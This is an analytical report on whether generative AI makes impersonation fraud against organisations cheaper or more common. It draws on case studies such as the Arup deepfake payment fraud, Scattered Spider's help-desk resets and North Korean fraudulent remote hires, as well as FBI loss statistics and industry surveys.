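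### Whether AI makes the cash-out cheaper

Recruiting a money mule takes persuasion, usually through a job advertisement, a relationship or a promise of commission, as *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (2026) describes. A language model can write the advertisement, answer applicants and keep up a romance. The model that Gressel and colleagues tested was better than human partners at getting people to install an app, though passing on a payment is a larger favour.

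Nobody seems to have measured whether criminals recruit more mules this way, or recruit them more cheaply. The laundering community that Sundriyal and colleagues studied said almost nothing about AI, but that may only be because launderers discuss it in private. Rapid7 saw packages on sale for opening accounts under false identities. If these work, they could eventually matter more than recruitment, since an invented customer takes no commission and can't steal the money.

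Cheaper recruitment would also leave much of the cost in place. In the $9,000 example, the $900 is the mule's share, which doesn't depend on the recruiter's labour. It would fall only if so many people volunteered that they undercut one another. The risk of a freeze wouldn't fall, and might rise if inexperienced recruits moved the money clumsily.

Cheap impersonation can still help a group that can't recruit more mules, because the group can choose larger payments to cash out. Suppose it can cash out 20 payments a month. If it deceives 20 companies, and the payments are spread evenly between nothing and $100,000, it moves about $1 million. If software lets it deceive 200 companies, it can use the same 20 accounts for the largest payments, which average about $95,000, and move $1.9 million. Deceiving ten times as many companies less than doubles the money moved, and only if the accounts can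 receive the larger payments without attracting attention.

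## Which ways into an organisation does impersonation change most?

Synthetic impersonation can only save an attacker the work of pretending to be someone, and the four routes into an organisation require very different amounts of that work. Court records, evidence to Parliament and company statements describe several attacks in enough detail to show which steps people still did themselves. They also show that a victim can lose far more than the attacker gains. In one case, the victim lost at least £25 million and the attackers don't seem to have earned anything.

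### False payment requests

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. According to the South China Morning Post, he then joined a video conference with people he took to be the finance chief and other colleagues. On their instructions he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, totalling HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million. Fortune (2024) reports that he had been suspicious at first but put his doubts aside.

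Arup has confirmed that the attackers used fake voices and images, according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*. It is less certain how they used them. Tech Monitor reports that Baron Chan, a senior superintendent in the Hong Kong police, told reporters he believed the fraudster had downloaded videos in advance and added artificial voices. If he is right, the attackers did not swap faces live. Recordings can't answer unexpected questions, but an employee may not ask any when facing several apparent executives and under orders to keep a secret.

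To stage this meeting without synthetic media, criminals would have needed several people who looked and sounded like particular Arup executives, people they could not have hired at any realistic wage. The software therefore made a new kind of attack possible, which is a bigger change than making an old one cheaper.

The rest was ordinary fraud work. Somebody had to find an employee who could make large payments, invent the transaction, run the meeting and have five local accounts ready. Arup says the attackers compromised none of its internal systems, according to Dezeen, so they probably couldn't read its emails. The secret deal let them work without that access. A false supplier has to know which invoices are due, but the employee had no paperwork to check a deal he had never heard of. The secrecy also gave him a reason not to ask his colleagues. He discovered the fraud when he asked headquarters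 about it, and all 15 transfers had gone through by the time the police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

Each account received about $5 million on average. If mules kept 10% and the attackers then sold the proceeds as cryptocurrency at a 15% discount, as in the earlier example, the attackers would have kept about $19.6 million. At $20,000 per attempt, they would then break even if about one attempt in 980 succeeded. Voice-only fraud had worked before on a smaller scale. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) cites a 2019 case in which criminals used software to imitate a chief executive's voice and obtained $243,000.

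The later fraud on an Oregon city government also failed because of the receiving account. The city had already sent the $6 million, so a more convincing fake would have made no difference, but a better account might have. The Arup attackers took about four times as much, spread over 15 transfers and five accounts.

### Help-desk resets

Attackers got into two British retailers eight days apart in April 2025. Archie Norman, the chairman of Marks & Spencer (M&S), told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that the intruders entered on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation". He said they posed as a specific person, using that person's details, and that the point of entry partly involved another company. Norman did not say whether they had telephoned a help desk or disguised a voice.

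M&S noticed the intrusion two days later and heard from the attackers directly only after about a week. Norman believed that whoever started the attack was working with DragonForce, a ransomware operation, which fits the market in specialist services described earlier. M&S estimated that the attack would reduce its profit by £300 million before insurance and other recoveries. It shut down many of its own systems as a defence, so much of that loss was lost trade rather than money that went to the attackers. Norman would not say whether M&S had paid a ransom.

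The Co-op gave the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee a clearer account. Rob Elsey, the Co-op's chief digital information officer, said the attackers had impersonated an employee and answered several security questions correctly to get the employee's account reset. They began to misuse it about an hour later, and the Co-op's systems raised an alarm within minutes. The attackers still copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth, but the company blocked them before they could deploy ransomware. It says it did not pay or communicate with them, so they may have earned nothing from the compromise.

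An older case shows how little a caller may need. The American cleaning products maker Clorox has sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its IT help desk, over an attack in August 2023. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes call transcripts that Clorox filed in court. According to Clorox, an agent reset an employee's passwords and second factor several times in one day without ever checking who was calling. The intruders used that account to find an employee in IT security, then got that person's access with two more calls.

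Clorox discovered the attackers after three hours but claims $380 million in damages. Cognizant blames Clorox's security and says it was hired only for a narrow range of help-desk work. If the transcripts are accurate, the caller didn't have to answer a security question, let alone sound like the employee.

The July 2025 update to FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023) describes more careful preparation by the group, which has made this route notorious. The group's callers find out what a company requires before it resets a password, and collect those details about a particular employee, often over several calls, before asking for the reset. They add personal information from social media, commercial databases and leaked data.

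Suppose all this takes ten calls of ten minutes each. At the American wage used earlier, the caller's time would cost about $58. Automated calls would cost about $20 at the price per minute in the ViKing trial. The possible gain is far larger. Krebs on Security's *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (2026) describes a US case against one member, Thalha Jubair, in which prosecutors allege 120 intrusions, the extortion of 47 US organisations and at least $115 million in ransoms. Those figures average nearly $1 million per intrusion, so the cost of the calls hardly affects whether the crime is profitable.

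Jubair and a younger man, Owen Flowers, pleaded guilty in June 2026 to an attack on Transport for London (TfL). The attack began with social engineering of the help desk, according to Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced over TfL attack*. According to the sentencing remarks in Judiciary of England and Wales' *R v Flowers and Jubair* (2026), the two worked with unknown others and combined social engineering with sophisticated software over four days. Flowers, who had recently turned 17, broadcast their progress to a small audience of enthusiasts. The judge concluded that the main motive was "selfish bravado" and did not mention a ransom.

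Repairing the damage cost TfL about £25 million according to the judge, £29 million in losses and recovery costs according to the National Crime Agency, and almost £40 million according to Computer Weekly. All 27,000 employees had to visit an office to reset their passwords because TfL could no longer be sure who was at the other end of a connection.

The case also suggests that the scarce input was people who knew how to work their way through a large organisation's systems. The National Crime Agency says that the action against these two men effectively halted the group's criminal activity, and that Microsoft's assessment supports this. The agency has an obvious interest in presenting its arrests as important. But if it is even roughly right, the group depended on a few people with this skill, and synthetic callers would not have replaced them, however many the group had.

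None of these accounts of how the intruders got in mentions a cloned voice. The intruders may still have used one, since a help desk may not know whether a caller's voice is cloned, and companies say little while the police are investigating. But a clone of a particular employee's voice would have helped little with agents who don't know the employees' voices. The convicted men also came from East London and the West Midlands, so they could call a British help desk in their own accents.

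A gang without fluent English speakers would gain more from synthetic speech. Cheap calls also allow more attempts on the same organisation. Norman told MPs that 50,000 people work on M&S's systems and that an attacker needs to be lucky with only one of them. If one call in 100 succeeded, 69 calls would give an even chance of getting in and would cost about $27 at ViKing's price. But a help desk that kept getting odd requests might become suspicious well before the 69th call, and the gang would still need somebody who could use an employee's account to extort a ransom.

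### Account takeover with stolen details

An attacker who signs in with stolen details doesn't have to look or sound like anyone. The FBI and CISA report that members of Scattered Spider sometimes bought employees' and contractors' credentials on criminal marketplaces. The group has also used malware that collects passwords and cookies from infected computers. A session cookie is a small piece of data that a website leaves in the browser to keep the user signed in. Someone who copies it can sometimes continue the session without the password or the second factor.

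According to the National Crime Agency, the TfL investigation found that Flowers had accessed an online tool that sold breached credentials, although that doesn't establish that he used them against TfL.

Generated text saves labour at the start of this route only if the attacker phishes for the password. An attacker who buys the password from a broker, or gets it from malicious software that has already collected it, doesn't need to impersonate anyone at this stage.

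According to an FBI and CISA advisory, Scattered Spider started with broad phishing campaigns that used web addresses based on the target company's name, and later turned to targeted emails and calls, which take far more labour per victim. The advisory gives no reason for the change, but two seem likely. Multi-factor sign-in had made passwords less useful on their own, and one large company could pay enough to justify many hours on the phone. Attackers who can earn a million dollars from an intrusion could afford the labour of impersonation before software took over any of it.

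Impersonation becomes useful again once the attacker is inside. Members of the group have contacted employees through the victim's own messaging systems to get higher levels of access. They have also searched the company's chat and email for signs that security staff had noticed them, and joined the conference calls where staff planned the response. An intruder writing from a colleague's real account has years of that person's messages to imitate.

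The Enron experiment suggests that language models are well suited to reading stolen messages. This used to take up the time of the people who could exploit what they found. If such people are as scarce as the TfL case suggests, saving their time could help attackers more than a fake voice would.

### Fraudulent hires

North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and takes the income. The US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026) describes the best-documented scheme. From about 2021 to October 2024, Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and their associates used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. The scheme earned North Korea more than $5 million, or about $50,000 per company.

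The department also repeats an official estimate from 2022 that individual workers can earn up to $300,000 a year and together bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. The Wang case suggests that a typical job brings in far less than $300,000.

Attackers sometimes gain more than money. One overseas worker in the scheme opened files containing export-controlled technical data at a California defence contractor. Herley's profit formula doesn't fit state-backed attackers, including workers who take such files for a government.

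The workers depended on people in the United States. The laptop an employer ships to a new recruit has to arrive at an American address and appear to operate from there. Helpers received the laptops, kept them running at home and connected them so that someone overseas could use them. Kejia Wang supervised at least five of these helpers, who between them hosted hundreds of computers. The Wangs also set up shell companies whose bank accounts received millions of dollars from the employers.

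The two Wangs and four other American helpers received nearly $700,000, about 14% of what the scheme earned for North Korea. This is slightly more than the 10% that the mule kept in the earlier example. Other cases give some idea of the going rates:

- Christina Chapman turned her home into a "laptop farm" and filled out identity forms for the workers. She charged them $176,850, according to Fortune (2025).
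- Oleksandr Didenko of Kyiv sold them stolen American identities, which they used to get jobs at 40 companies. He agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million, according to US Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.
- Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, whose separate cases HSToday's *DOJ Sentences 2 Men in North Korean Remote IT Worker Scheme* describes, hosted laptops at home. The two operations brought in $1.2 million in wages and cost employers more than $1.5 million to clean up, according to Daily Security Review's *Two Americans Jailed for Running North Korean IT Worker Laptop Farms*.

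In another case with three American helpers, the vast majority of the money went to the workers overseas, according to the US Department of Justice (2026).

Getting the money out is easier here than in a payment fraud, because the employer believes it owes the wages. Nobody asks a bank to freeze them, so there is no hurry to move the money. Authorities seized 29 accounts used to launder income from the Wang scheme and found only tens of thousands of dollars in them. The helpers, however, have to live where the laptops are, which puts them within reach of American courts. Kejia Wang received nine years in prison, Zhenxing Wang nearly eight, Didenko five, and Knoot and Prince 18 months each.

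The department's account of the Wang case doesn't mention synthetic faces, voices or documents, and the scheme began before the current tools existed. The evidence that applicants fake their interviews comes mainly from the FBI's complaint data. Fraudulent hiring was already a working business without AI, so the question is which of its costs AI reduces.

One way in is the job interview. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 adverts on a website where both AI agents and people can hire human workers. Four sought someone to stand in for another person professionally, at a median of $60 an hour. The most explicit was for a native English speaker to act as the applicant in every interview and then in daily communication with the team. It offered about 30 hours of work, or $1,800, and a related advert from the same poster drew 72 applications.

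Four adverts over about two weeks in February 2026 are very thin evidence. They show what the posters offered, and requesters on the site filled only a small share of the places they advertised. But 72 applicants suggest that finding a stand-in isn't hard, and $1,800 is less than 4% of the $50,000 an average job in the Wang scheme brought in. An attacker who could already pay that for the interviews would not gain much from free AI impersonation.

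Impersonation saves more on the daily meetings. A stand-in who appears for half an hour on each of 250 working days costs $7,500 a year. If the worker can attend instead, using a replaced face and a synthetic voice, renting a computer at $2 an hour costs $250 a year. The worker still has to follow the conversation, say something sensible, and keep up the same face for months in front of people who see it every day. None of the video studies described earlier tested that.

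AI might also help with forging identity documents, though the evidence points to a smaller effect than one would expect. Vinogradov tried to produce and alter identity documents with a range of publicly available image models. The models copied the layout and colours convincingly, but garbled small lettering and smoothed away the fine patterns that make documents hard to counterfeit. When he asked for a new portrait, the models often changed the texture of the whole card.

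In his view, underground services that advertise AI-made documents seem to rely mainly on templates and ordinary image editing, perhaps with a generated portrait or signature. He based his conclusions on trained visual judgment and didn't measure how many fakes would pass a real check. He also didn't adapt the models, which a motivated forger might do.

An employer is unlikely to look as closely as he did. Vinogradov notes that a blurred or low-resolution photograph hides the flaws that reveal a forgery, and a remote recruit may send only that kind of image. The document also matters less when the identity belongs to a real person, as it did in the Wang scheme, because a record check then finds that person and the forger may have to change only the photograph.

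AI could matter more after the impostor is hired. To keep earning, the impostor has to write programs and answer colleagues in fluent English. A language model can help with both, and if it lets one worker hold two jobs, it doubles that worker's income, whereas using AI to replace a face saves a few thousand dollars a year. Each additional job still needs another identity and another laptop in somebody's home.

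### Comparing the routes

| Route | Work that software can take over | Attacker's gain in documented cases | What people still do | Evidence that attackers used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False payment request | Writing messages, playing executives in a meeting | $243,000 in 2019, $25.6 million from Arup, both before cash-out | Choose the employee, supply accounts, move the money | Strong for Arup, where police and the company agree |
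| Help-desk reset | Speaking to the help desk | Nothing known from the Co-op or TfL, an alleged average of nearly $1 million per intrusion in the US case against Jubair | Work through the network, extort the victim | None in official or company accounts |
| Account takeover | Writing phishing emails, reading stolen messages | Depends on what the attacker does with the access | Get past the second factor, exploit the account | Experiments only; the documented cases involve bought or stolen details |
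| Fraudulent hire | Applications, interviews, daily meetings, part of the job itself | About $50,000 per company in the Wang scheme | Host laptops, receive wages, attend meetings | FBI complaint data, but not the Wang case |

The Arup case shows the largest change, because no attacker could have staged that meeting with human mimics. But it is a single success, and nobody can work out what the next faked meeting is worth to an attacker without knowing how many have failed. The break-even rate of one in 980 measures only how often the attackers could have failed without losing money.

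The alleged gains from help-desk resets are also large, but the callers succeeded using their own voices. Impersonation software would mostly help people who can't make these calls themselves, and the public cases don't show whether such people have the skills to profit from the access.

Fraudulent hiring may matter more to a smaller organisation, because the attacker's income depends on the salary and hardly at all on the employer's size. The manufacturer with 400 staff is a poor target for a ransomware crew that can attack M&S, but it may pay a remote programmer nearly as much as a large company would. If software gets an impostor through the interview and later meetings, the number of such hires will depend largely on how many people will risk years in prison to keep a stranger's laptop running at home.

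## What do recorded losses show?

Single cases such as the Arup fraud can't show whether insider-style attacks are becoming more common or more costly. The best long record is the FBI's yearly count of complaints about BEC, the category that covers false payment requests. It begins years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If cheap impersonation had greatly increased these frauds, losses should have started climbing faster at some point after that.

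### BEC losses before and after 2022

The figures below come from the FBI's 2019 report, its *2022 Internet Crime Report* and its report for 2025. The last two columns are in 2025 dollars, adjusted using the US consumer price index, which rose about 26% between 2019 and 2025.

| Year | Complaints | Reported loss | Mean loss | Loss in 2025 dollars | Mean loss in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
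| 2019 | 23,775 | $1.78 billion | $75,000 | $2.24 billion | $94,000 |
| 2020 | 19,369 | $1.87 billion | $96,000 | $2.32 billion | $120,000 |
| 2021 | 19,954 | $2.40 billion | $120,000 | $2.85 billion | $143,000 |
| 2022 | 21,832 | $2.74 billion | $126,000 | $3.02 billion | $138,000 |
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 | $3.11 billion | $145,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 | $2.84 billion | $133,000 |
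| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

The 2025 loss is the highest in the table before adjusting for inflation, but almost all the real growth came before generative AI. In 2025 dollars, losses rose by 35% between 2019 and 2022 and by about 1% between 2022 and 2025. If the earlier growth of roughly 10% a year had continued, the 2025 figure would have been about $4 billion.

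The trend flattened after 2022, but this is not evidence that AI reduced fraud. The pandemic pushed invoices and approvals into email, which may have caused an unusual rise in 2020 and 2021, and nobody knows what losses would have been without AI.

BEC complaints rose by 15.5% in 2025, less than the rise of about 18% across all the crime types in the FBI's table. That increase in BEC complaints is the only change that looks like something cheap attempts might produce. The mean BEC loss fell the same year, possibly because attackers were reaching smaller organisations or because more people with modest losses were reporting them.

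Some accounts give the number of BEC complaints in 2025 as 21,442, which is the 2024 figure. ScamWatchHQ, for example, divides the 2025 losses by that number and gets a mean of about $140,000. The mistake hides the jump in complaints and makes the average loss appear to have risen when it fell.

The series has other limits as a measure of insider-style attacks. It includes home buyers who wire money to a false lawyer, as well as companies. It also misses most attacks through the other three routes, because each complaint gets only one crime type. An attack that starts with a help-desk reset and ends in ransomware would normally count as ransomware, and the FBI recorded only $32 million of ransomware losses in 2025. That total normally excludes lost business and the cost of recovery, and some victims give no figure. M&S alone expected its attack to cost £300 million before insurance.

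Fraudulent hires also fit the categories poorly. The FBI defines employment fraud as a crime against someone who believes they have a real job, so an employer who has hired an impostor has no obvious category to report it under.

CyberScoop notes that many victims don't report to the FBI. A constant rate of under-reporting would make every year's total too low without affecting the trend, but the rate may have changed.

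Australia's figures moved differently and show no clear AI effect either. Its consumer regulator, the ACCC, put losses to payment redirection, in which a fraudster substitutes new bank details, at about A$224 million in 2022, A$92 million in 2023 and A$153 million in 2024. Losses more than halved in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and in 2024 were still well below the 2022 level. In a country of Australia's size, a few large thefts can cause swings like these.

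### The FBI's first count of AI

The 2025 report was the first in which the FBI counted complaints that mention AI. It received 22,364 of them, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion total. The table shows some of the main types of fraud.

| Type of fraud | AI-linked complaints | Share of complaints of this type | AI-linked losses | Share of losses of this type |
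|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| BEC | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support | 574 | 1.2% | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10 million | 4.8% |

Investment scams make up 71% of the AI-linked losses. Only 135 of the AI-linked complaints are listed as BEC, though the true figure may be somewhat higher. Almost 8,900 AI-linked complaints, with about $95 million in losses, don't appear under any crime type in the FBI's tables.

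The average loss from AI-linked business email compromise (BEC) was about $224,000, nearly twice the average for all BEC. This doesn't show that AI helps criminals steal larger sums, because a single $14 million loss among the 135 AI-linked losses would account for the entire difference.

The count depends on what victims notice and choose to mention. An accounts clerk who pays a false invoice has no reason to suspect that a language model wrote the email, because a well-written email looks the same whoever wrote it. The FBI thinks many investment victims don't realise how far AI was involved, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports the FBI's view that the AI figures could be too low. SecureWorld goes further and calls the $893 million a minimum.

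The total can also include scams that didn't use AI, so it isn't strictly a floor. The FBI applies the AI label to any complaint that refers to AI. A scam selling shares in an imaginary AI company, or access to a nonexistent trading robot, could qualify even if people wrote every word of it. This is a particular worry for investment scams, which dominate the total. Victims may also guess that AI was involved because that is less embarrassing than falling for an ordinary trick.

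Even a perfectly accurate label for AI involvement would not measure the losses AI caused. Suppose language models wrote the messages behind half of BEC losses in 2025, and human fraudsters would otherwise have written equally effective ones. About $1.5 billion would then be attributed to AI, although victims would have lost the same amount without it. To measure AI's effect, we would have to know how much victims would have lost if criminals had not had it.

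### Surveys of security chiefs

Survey data suggest that deepfakes, meaning synthetic voices and video of people, are far more common than the 135 complaints imply. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, surveyed 297 heads of cybersecurity between March and May 2026. Gibson (2026) reports in *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise* that 41% had recorded at least one incident involving a deepfake on an employee's audio call in the previous 12 months, and 36% at least one on a video call. Ordinary methods were more common, with 79% reporting an email phishing or BEC incident.

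Hinton (2026), in *Four In Ten CISOs Have Met A Deepfake On A Work Call*, points out that the survey counts attempts that staff detected as well as those that succeeded, so the 41% figure measures exposure to these attacks rather than loss.

The figure was also no higher than a year earlier. Gartner's *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) reports 43% for audio and 37% for video, from 302 cybersecurity leaders. With samples of about 300, a change of less than about eight percentage points could easily be due to chance. The two surveys may also have questioned slightly different kinds of people, but a large increase should still have been visible.

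Gartner (2025) announced in a press release that 62% of organisations had experienced a deepfake attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Deepfake Attacks Hit Two-Thirds of Businesses*, that figure also includes attacks on automated checks, such as face or voice recognition. Comparing it with the 41% for audio calls in 2026 would therefore wrongly suggest that the threat had shrunk by a third.

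A question about "at least one" incident gives little information about volume, because a company that received one fake call counts the same as one that received fifty. But if the calls had reached companies at random, doubling them would have raised the share from 43% to about 68%. Since the share didn't rise, either the number of calls that companies noticed did not double, or the extra calls went to companies already receiving them. Better fakes may also have gone unnoticed.

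Few of the incidents seem to have caused serious harm. According to Brownpipe's account of the 2025 survey, 6% of the audio cases led to disruption, financial loss or stolen intellectual property. That is about eight of the 302 organisations surveyed. The 6% may not be exact, because Brownpipe's percentages for audio and video each differ from Gartner's by one percentage point.

A survey by Pindrop, which sells deepfake detection software, produced much more alarming results. It questioned 250 security leaders at American companies with at least 1,000 employees. According to IT Business Net's *Deepfakes Are Hitting the Enterprise, but 90% Lack Purpose-Built Defenses* (2026), which carries Pindrop's press release, 74% had "encountered or suspect" a deepfake attack in the past year. Only 10% had tools designed to detect one, so most of those reporting an attack must have relied on their own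 judgement or on what they learned afterwards.

Among the companies that had met or suspected an attack, nearly half reported costs of $500,000 or more, and about a quarter reported at least $1 million. These costs include repairs and staff time as well as stolen money (Pogorelec, 2026, *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one*). If the United States has about 10,000 companies of this size and Pindrop's sample represents them, deepfakes cost them at least $2.7 billion in a year, which is close to the total that victims of all sizes reported to the FBI for all BEC. This estimate seems likely to be too high, either because a good many of the suspected deepfakes were something else or because the companies most interested in deepfakes were the most willing to answer. It could still be right if companies report very little to the FBI or if repairs are most of the cost.

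Pindrop also says that AI-driven attacks in its own data rose by 1,680%, or almost 18-fold, between the last quarter of 2024 and June 2026. Gartner found no increase between two surveys during roughly the same period. Pindrop's press release doesn't give the starting number, so the rise could have been from a few dozen cases or from several thousand. Its count also depends on how many customers use its software and what the software can recognise.

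Other sponsors have similar interests. *Beyond Detection* (2025), from the email security company IRONSCALES, puts a cost of $280,000 in its subtitle. In the report's survey, 99% of respondents said they were confident in their defences, while more than 63% said they were very concerned about deepfakes.

Verizon, which sells network and security services, compiles its annual breach report from records of actual breaches instead of asking for opinions. Ucar's *Deepfake Statistics 2026* quotes the report's 2026 finding that 62% of breaches involved the human element. Ucar runs Keepnet, whose product is meant to reduce the risk from employees' mistakes. The "human element" includes careless errors as well as deception, so the figure doesn't show how often the deception was synthetic. Ucar quotes it alongside Gartner's figure for deepfake incidents, which is also 62%, and a hurried reader could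 easily confuse the two.

### How one answer can distort a loss survey

Estimates of losses are less reliable than estimates of how many companies had an incident. In a 2011 paper on cybercrime surveys, Florêncio and Herley gave two main reasons. Most people lose nothing and a few lose a great deal, so an estimate of the total depends on a handful of answers. The errors also don't cancel out, because nobody can report a negative loss to balance someone else's exaggeration.

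In their example, one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000. Scaled up to 200 million adults, that single answer adds $10 billion to the national total. It adds that much even if the person lied, misremembered or typed an extra zero.

Company surveys have fewer respondents, who report larger losses. If 250 companies represent 10,000, each answer counts 40 times, and one mistaken claim of $25 million adds $1 billion to the estimated total. Pindrop reports how many companies had losses above certain thresholds instead of an average, which limits the effect of one enormous answer. But this doesn't help if many respondents blame ordinary security incidents on suspected deepfakes.

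The FBI's figures avoid the scaling problem because the bureau adds up the complaints it receives instead of extrapolating from a sample. Its analysts also review complaints and adjust losses where they think it appropriate. The totals can still depend on a few cases, especially in small categories. One more fraud the size of Arup's ($25.6 million) would have almost doubled the AI-linked BEC total for 2025.

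### Which explanations fit

The simplest explanation for the flat series is that AI had little effect on payment fraud by the end of 2025. Real losses in 2025 were almost the same as in 2022, and the share of companies reporting deepfake calls did not rise. This explanation fits less well with the daily use of AI that scam insiders described to Gressel and colleagues. But those insiders ran romance and investment scams, and business fraudsters may have been slower to adopt AI.

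Alternatively, criminals may have adopted AI widely and used it to do the same amount of fraud with less labour. A crew that replaces its translator with a chatbot and still diverts 20 payments a month earns more, but its victims lose the same amount as before. The shortage of bank accounts is one reason the number might stay at 20. Loss figures would look the same if AI had no effect, because they don't include the criminals' expenses.

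The average loss fell by about 15% after inflation between 2023 and 2025. It should have risen if attackers short of accounts had been using AI to find larger payments to cash out. Either attackers were not doing this, or a larger number of small frauds hid the effect.

Better defence could also have hidden a rise in attempts. The gap between the two-fifths of security chiefs who reported a deepfake call and the 135 complaints to the FBI suggests that staff stop most of these attempts, or that the attempts cause little loss. But there is no sign that defenders improved fast enough to cancel out a surge. A surge should have increased complaints about phishing and spoofing, but they fell by 36% between 2023 and 2025. People may, however, have stopped reporting emails they ignored.

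Recovery of stolen money doesn't appear to have improved either. In 2022, banks put a hold on 73% of the $590 million in domestic BEC transfers that the FBI asked them to stop. The 2025 rate, which covers all types of fraud and includes transfers abroad, was 58%. The comparison is imperfect, partly because the cases have changed. The FBI says the team that requests these freezes used to deal mostly with BEC and now handles more tech support scams and account takeovers, and a single takeover can spread 50 or more payments across different banks. The FBI also doesn't state in its data notes whether it subtracts frozen money from reported losses, so criminals may have kept considerably less than $3 billion.

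Criminals may instead have used cheap impersonation in other frauds. Reported losses from all internet crime doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $20.9 billion in 2025, while BEC's share fell from 27% to 15%. Losses to criminals posing as government officials more than tripled, and losses to tech support scams and investment scams each grew about 2.6-fold. All three types of fraud depend on impersonation, and a language model could help with any of them.

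But much of this growth started too early for AI to have caused it. Reported investment losses rose almost tenfold between 2020 and 2022, from $336 million to $3.3 billion, and have grown more slowly since. Romance scams, where there is good evidence that criminals use AI, cost victims less in 2025 than in 2021, even before adjusting for inflation. Some romance scam losses are probably counted as investment losses, because many fake investments now begin on dating apps.

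The ease of payment seems to explain the pattern better than the ease of impersonation. Losses in complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for at least 70% of the increase in total losses between 2022 and 2025. Companies rarely pay suppliers in cryptocurrency, so this fits the evidence that the difficulty of cashing out, not of persuading victims, limits payment fraud.

The most plausible reading is that AI saved some business fraudsters labour without greatly increasing what companies lost. A modest increase could still be hidden in these figures, since BEC losses can change by almost $300 million from one year to the next. The data stop in December 2025, before this year's models appeared. The FBI should publish its 2026 figures in the spring of 2027, allowing the first year-on-year comparison of its AI count. A rise could mean that criminals used AI more or that more victims thought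 to mention it.

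## How are the number of attacks and the choice of targets likely to change?

The cost of writing messages can't have been what protected larger firms. In the phishing model of Heiding and colleagues, AI cuts the cost per successful compromise, excluding cash-out, from about $215 to $11 for a low-wage attacker and from $1,357 to $50 for a high-wage one. Targets worth an amount between the old and new costs should now be profitable to attack, but few payments between companies are that small. The mean BEC loss in the FBI's 2025 figures was $123,000. Even if deceiving an accounts team took 100 times as many handwritten emails as the model's phishing, a low-wage attacker would spend only about $21,500 per success.

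Attackers' limited time better explains why some profitable targets escape. Herley points out that internet users would outnumber even two million cybercriminals by a thousand to one. Suppose a fraudster works 2,000 hours a year and each success takes 100 hours of research, mailbox reading and correspondence. That allows 20 successes, so the fraudster picks the 20 most promising targets. A manufacturer with 400 staff might be profitable to attack and still escape, because the fraudster can earn more from other targets in the same time. If software cuts the work to 25 hours per success, the fraudster has time for 80 successes and can attack less promising targets too.

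Columbia Engineering reports that its study with the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda estimated that AI wrote 51% of spam in April 2025, but only about 14% of business email compromise (BEC) emails. This difference fits the explanation that message costs matter much more to a spammer than to someone diverting a $100,000 payment.

### Four scenarios

Each scenario in the table changes one quantity and leaves the others alone.

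| What changes | Number of attempts | Smallest target worth attacking | Languages and countries reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts get cheaper | Rises steeply | Gets smaller, roughly in line with the cost of an attempt | Many more, because software also translates |
| Profiling ranks targets better | Falls, while successes rise | Gets smaller where clues are good | Mainly places with plenty of public information |
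| Software holds the conversation too | Rises beyond what staff could handle | Gets smaller, most of all for high-wage attackers | Any language the software handles well |
| Cash-out capacity stays fixed | Rises a little, to give attackers more choice | Gets larger | Only places where attackers can use bank accounts |

Cheaper attempts make smaller payments worth pursuing. By the break-even formula, if one target in 1,000 would pay, an attempt that costs $20 needs a net gain of about $20,000 to be worthwhile. At 20 cents an attempt, the threshold falls to about $200, so a firm whose typical supplier payment is $15,000 becomes worth attacking. Costs won't fall to zero, though. Herley argues that if any attack were free, criminals would hit every target continuously, and we would see far more spam than we do.

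**Better profiling.** The earlier example had a million targets, of whom 1,000 were viable. Each of those was worth $2,000 after paying for the attempt, so only the attempts on other targets reduce the profit. The attacker ranked a viable target above a non-viable one 90% of the time. Raising that to 99% gives these results:

| Cost of an attempt | Correct rankings | Targets approached | Viable targets reached | Profit |
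|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 90% | 15,000 | 358 | $0.42 million |
| $20 | 99% | 10,300 | 828 | $1.47 million |
| $0.20 | 90% | 643,000 | 985 | $1.84 million |
| $0.20 | 99% | 173,000 | 990 | $1.95 million |

Better profiling more than triples profit when attempts are expensive but adds only 6% when they are cheap. At 20 cents per attempt, its main effect is that far fewer people receive a fraudulent message.

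Ranking targets this well would be remarkable. Herley compares it to mammograms, which detect about 94% of cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy patients. That is slightly worse than 99% on the same kind of curve, even though doctors have had decades of work and millions of examples to learn from. No fraudster has comparable records. The available clues also vary by country, since some publish company accounts and directors' names and others don't.

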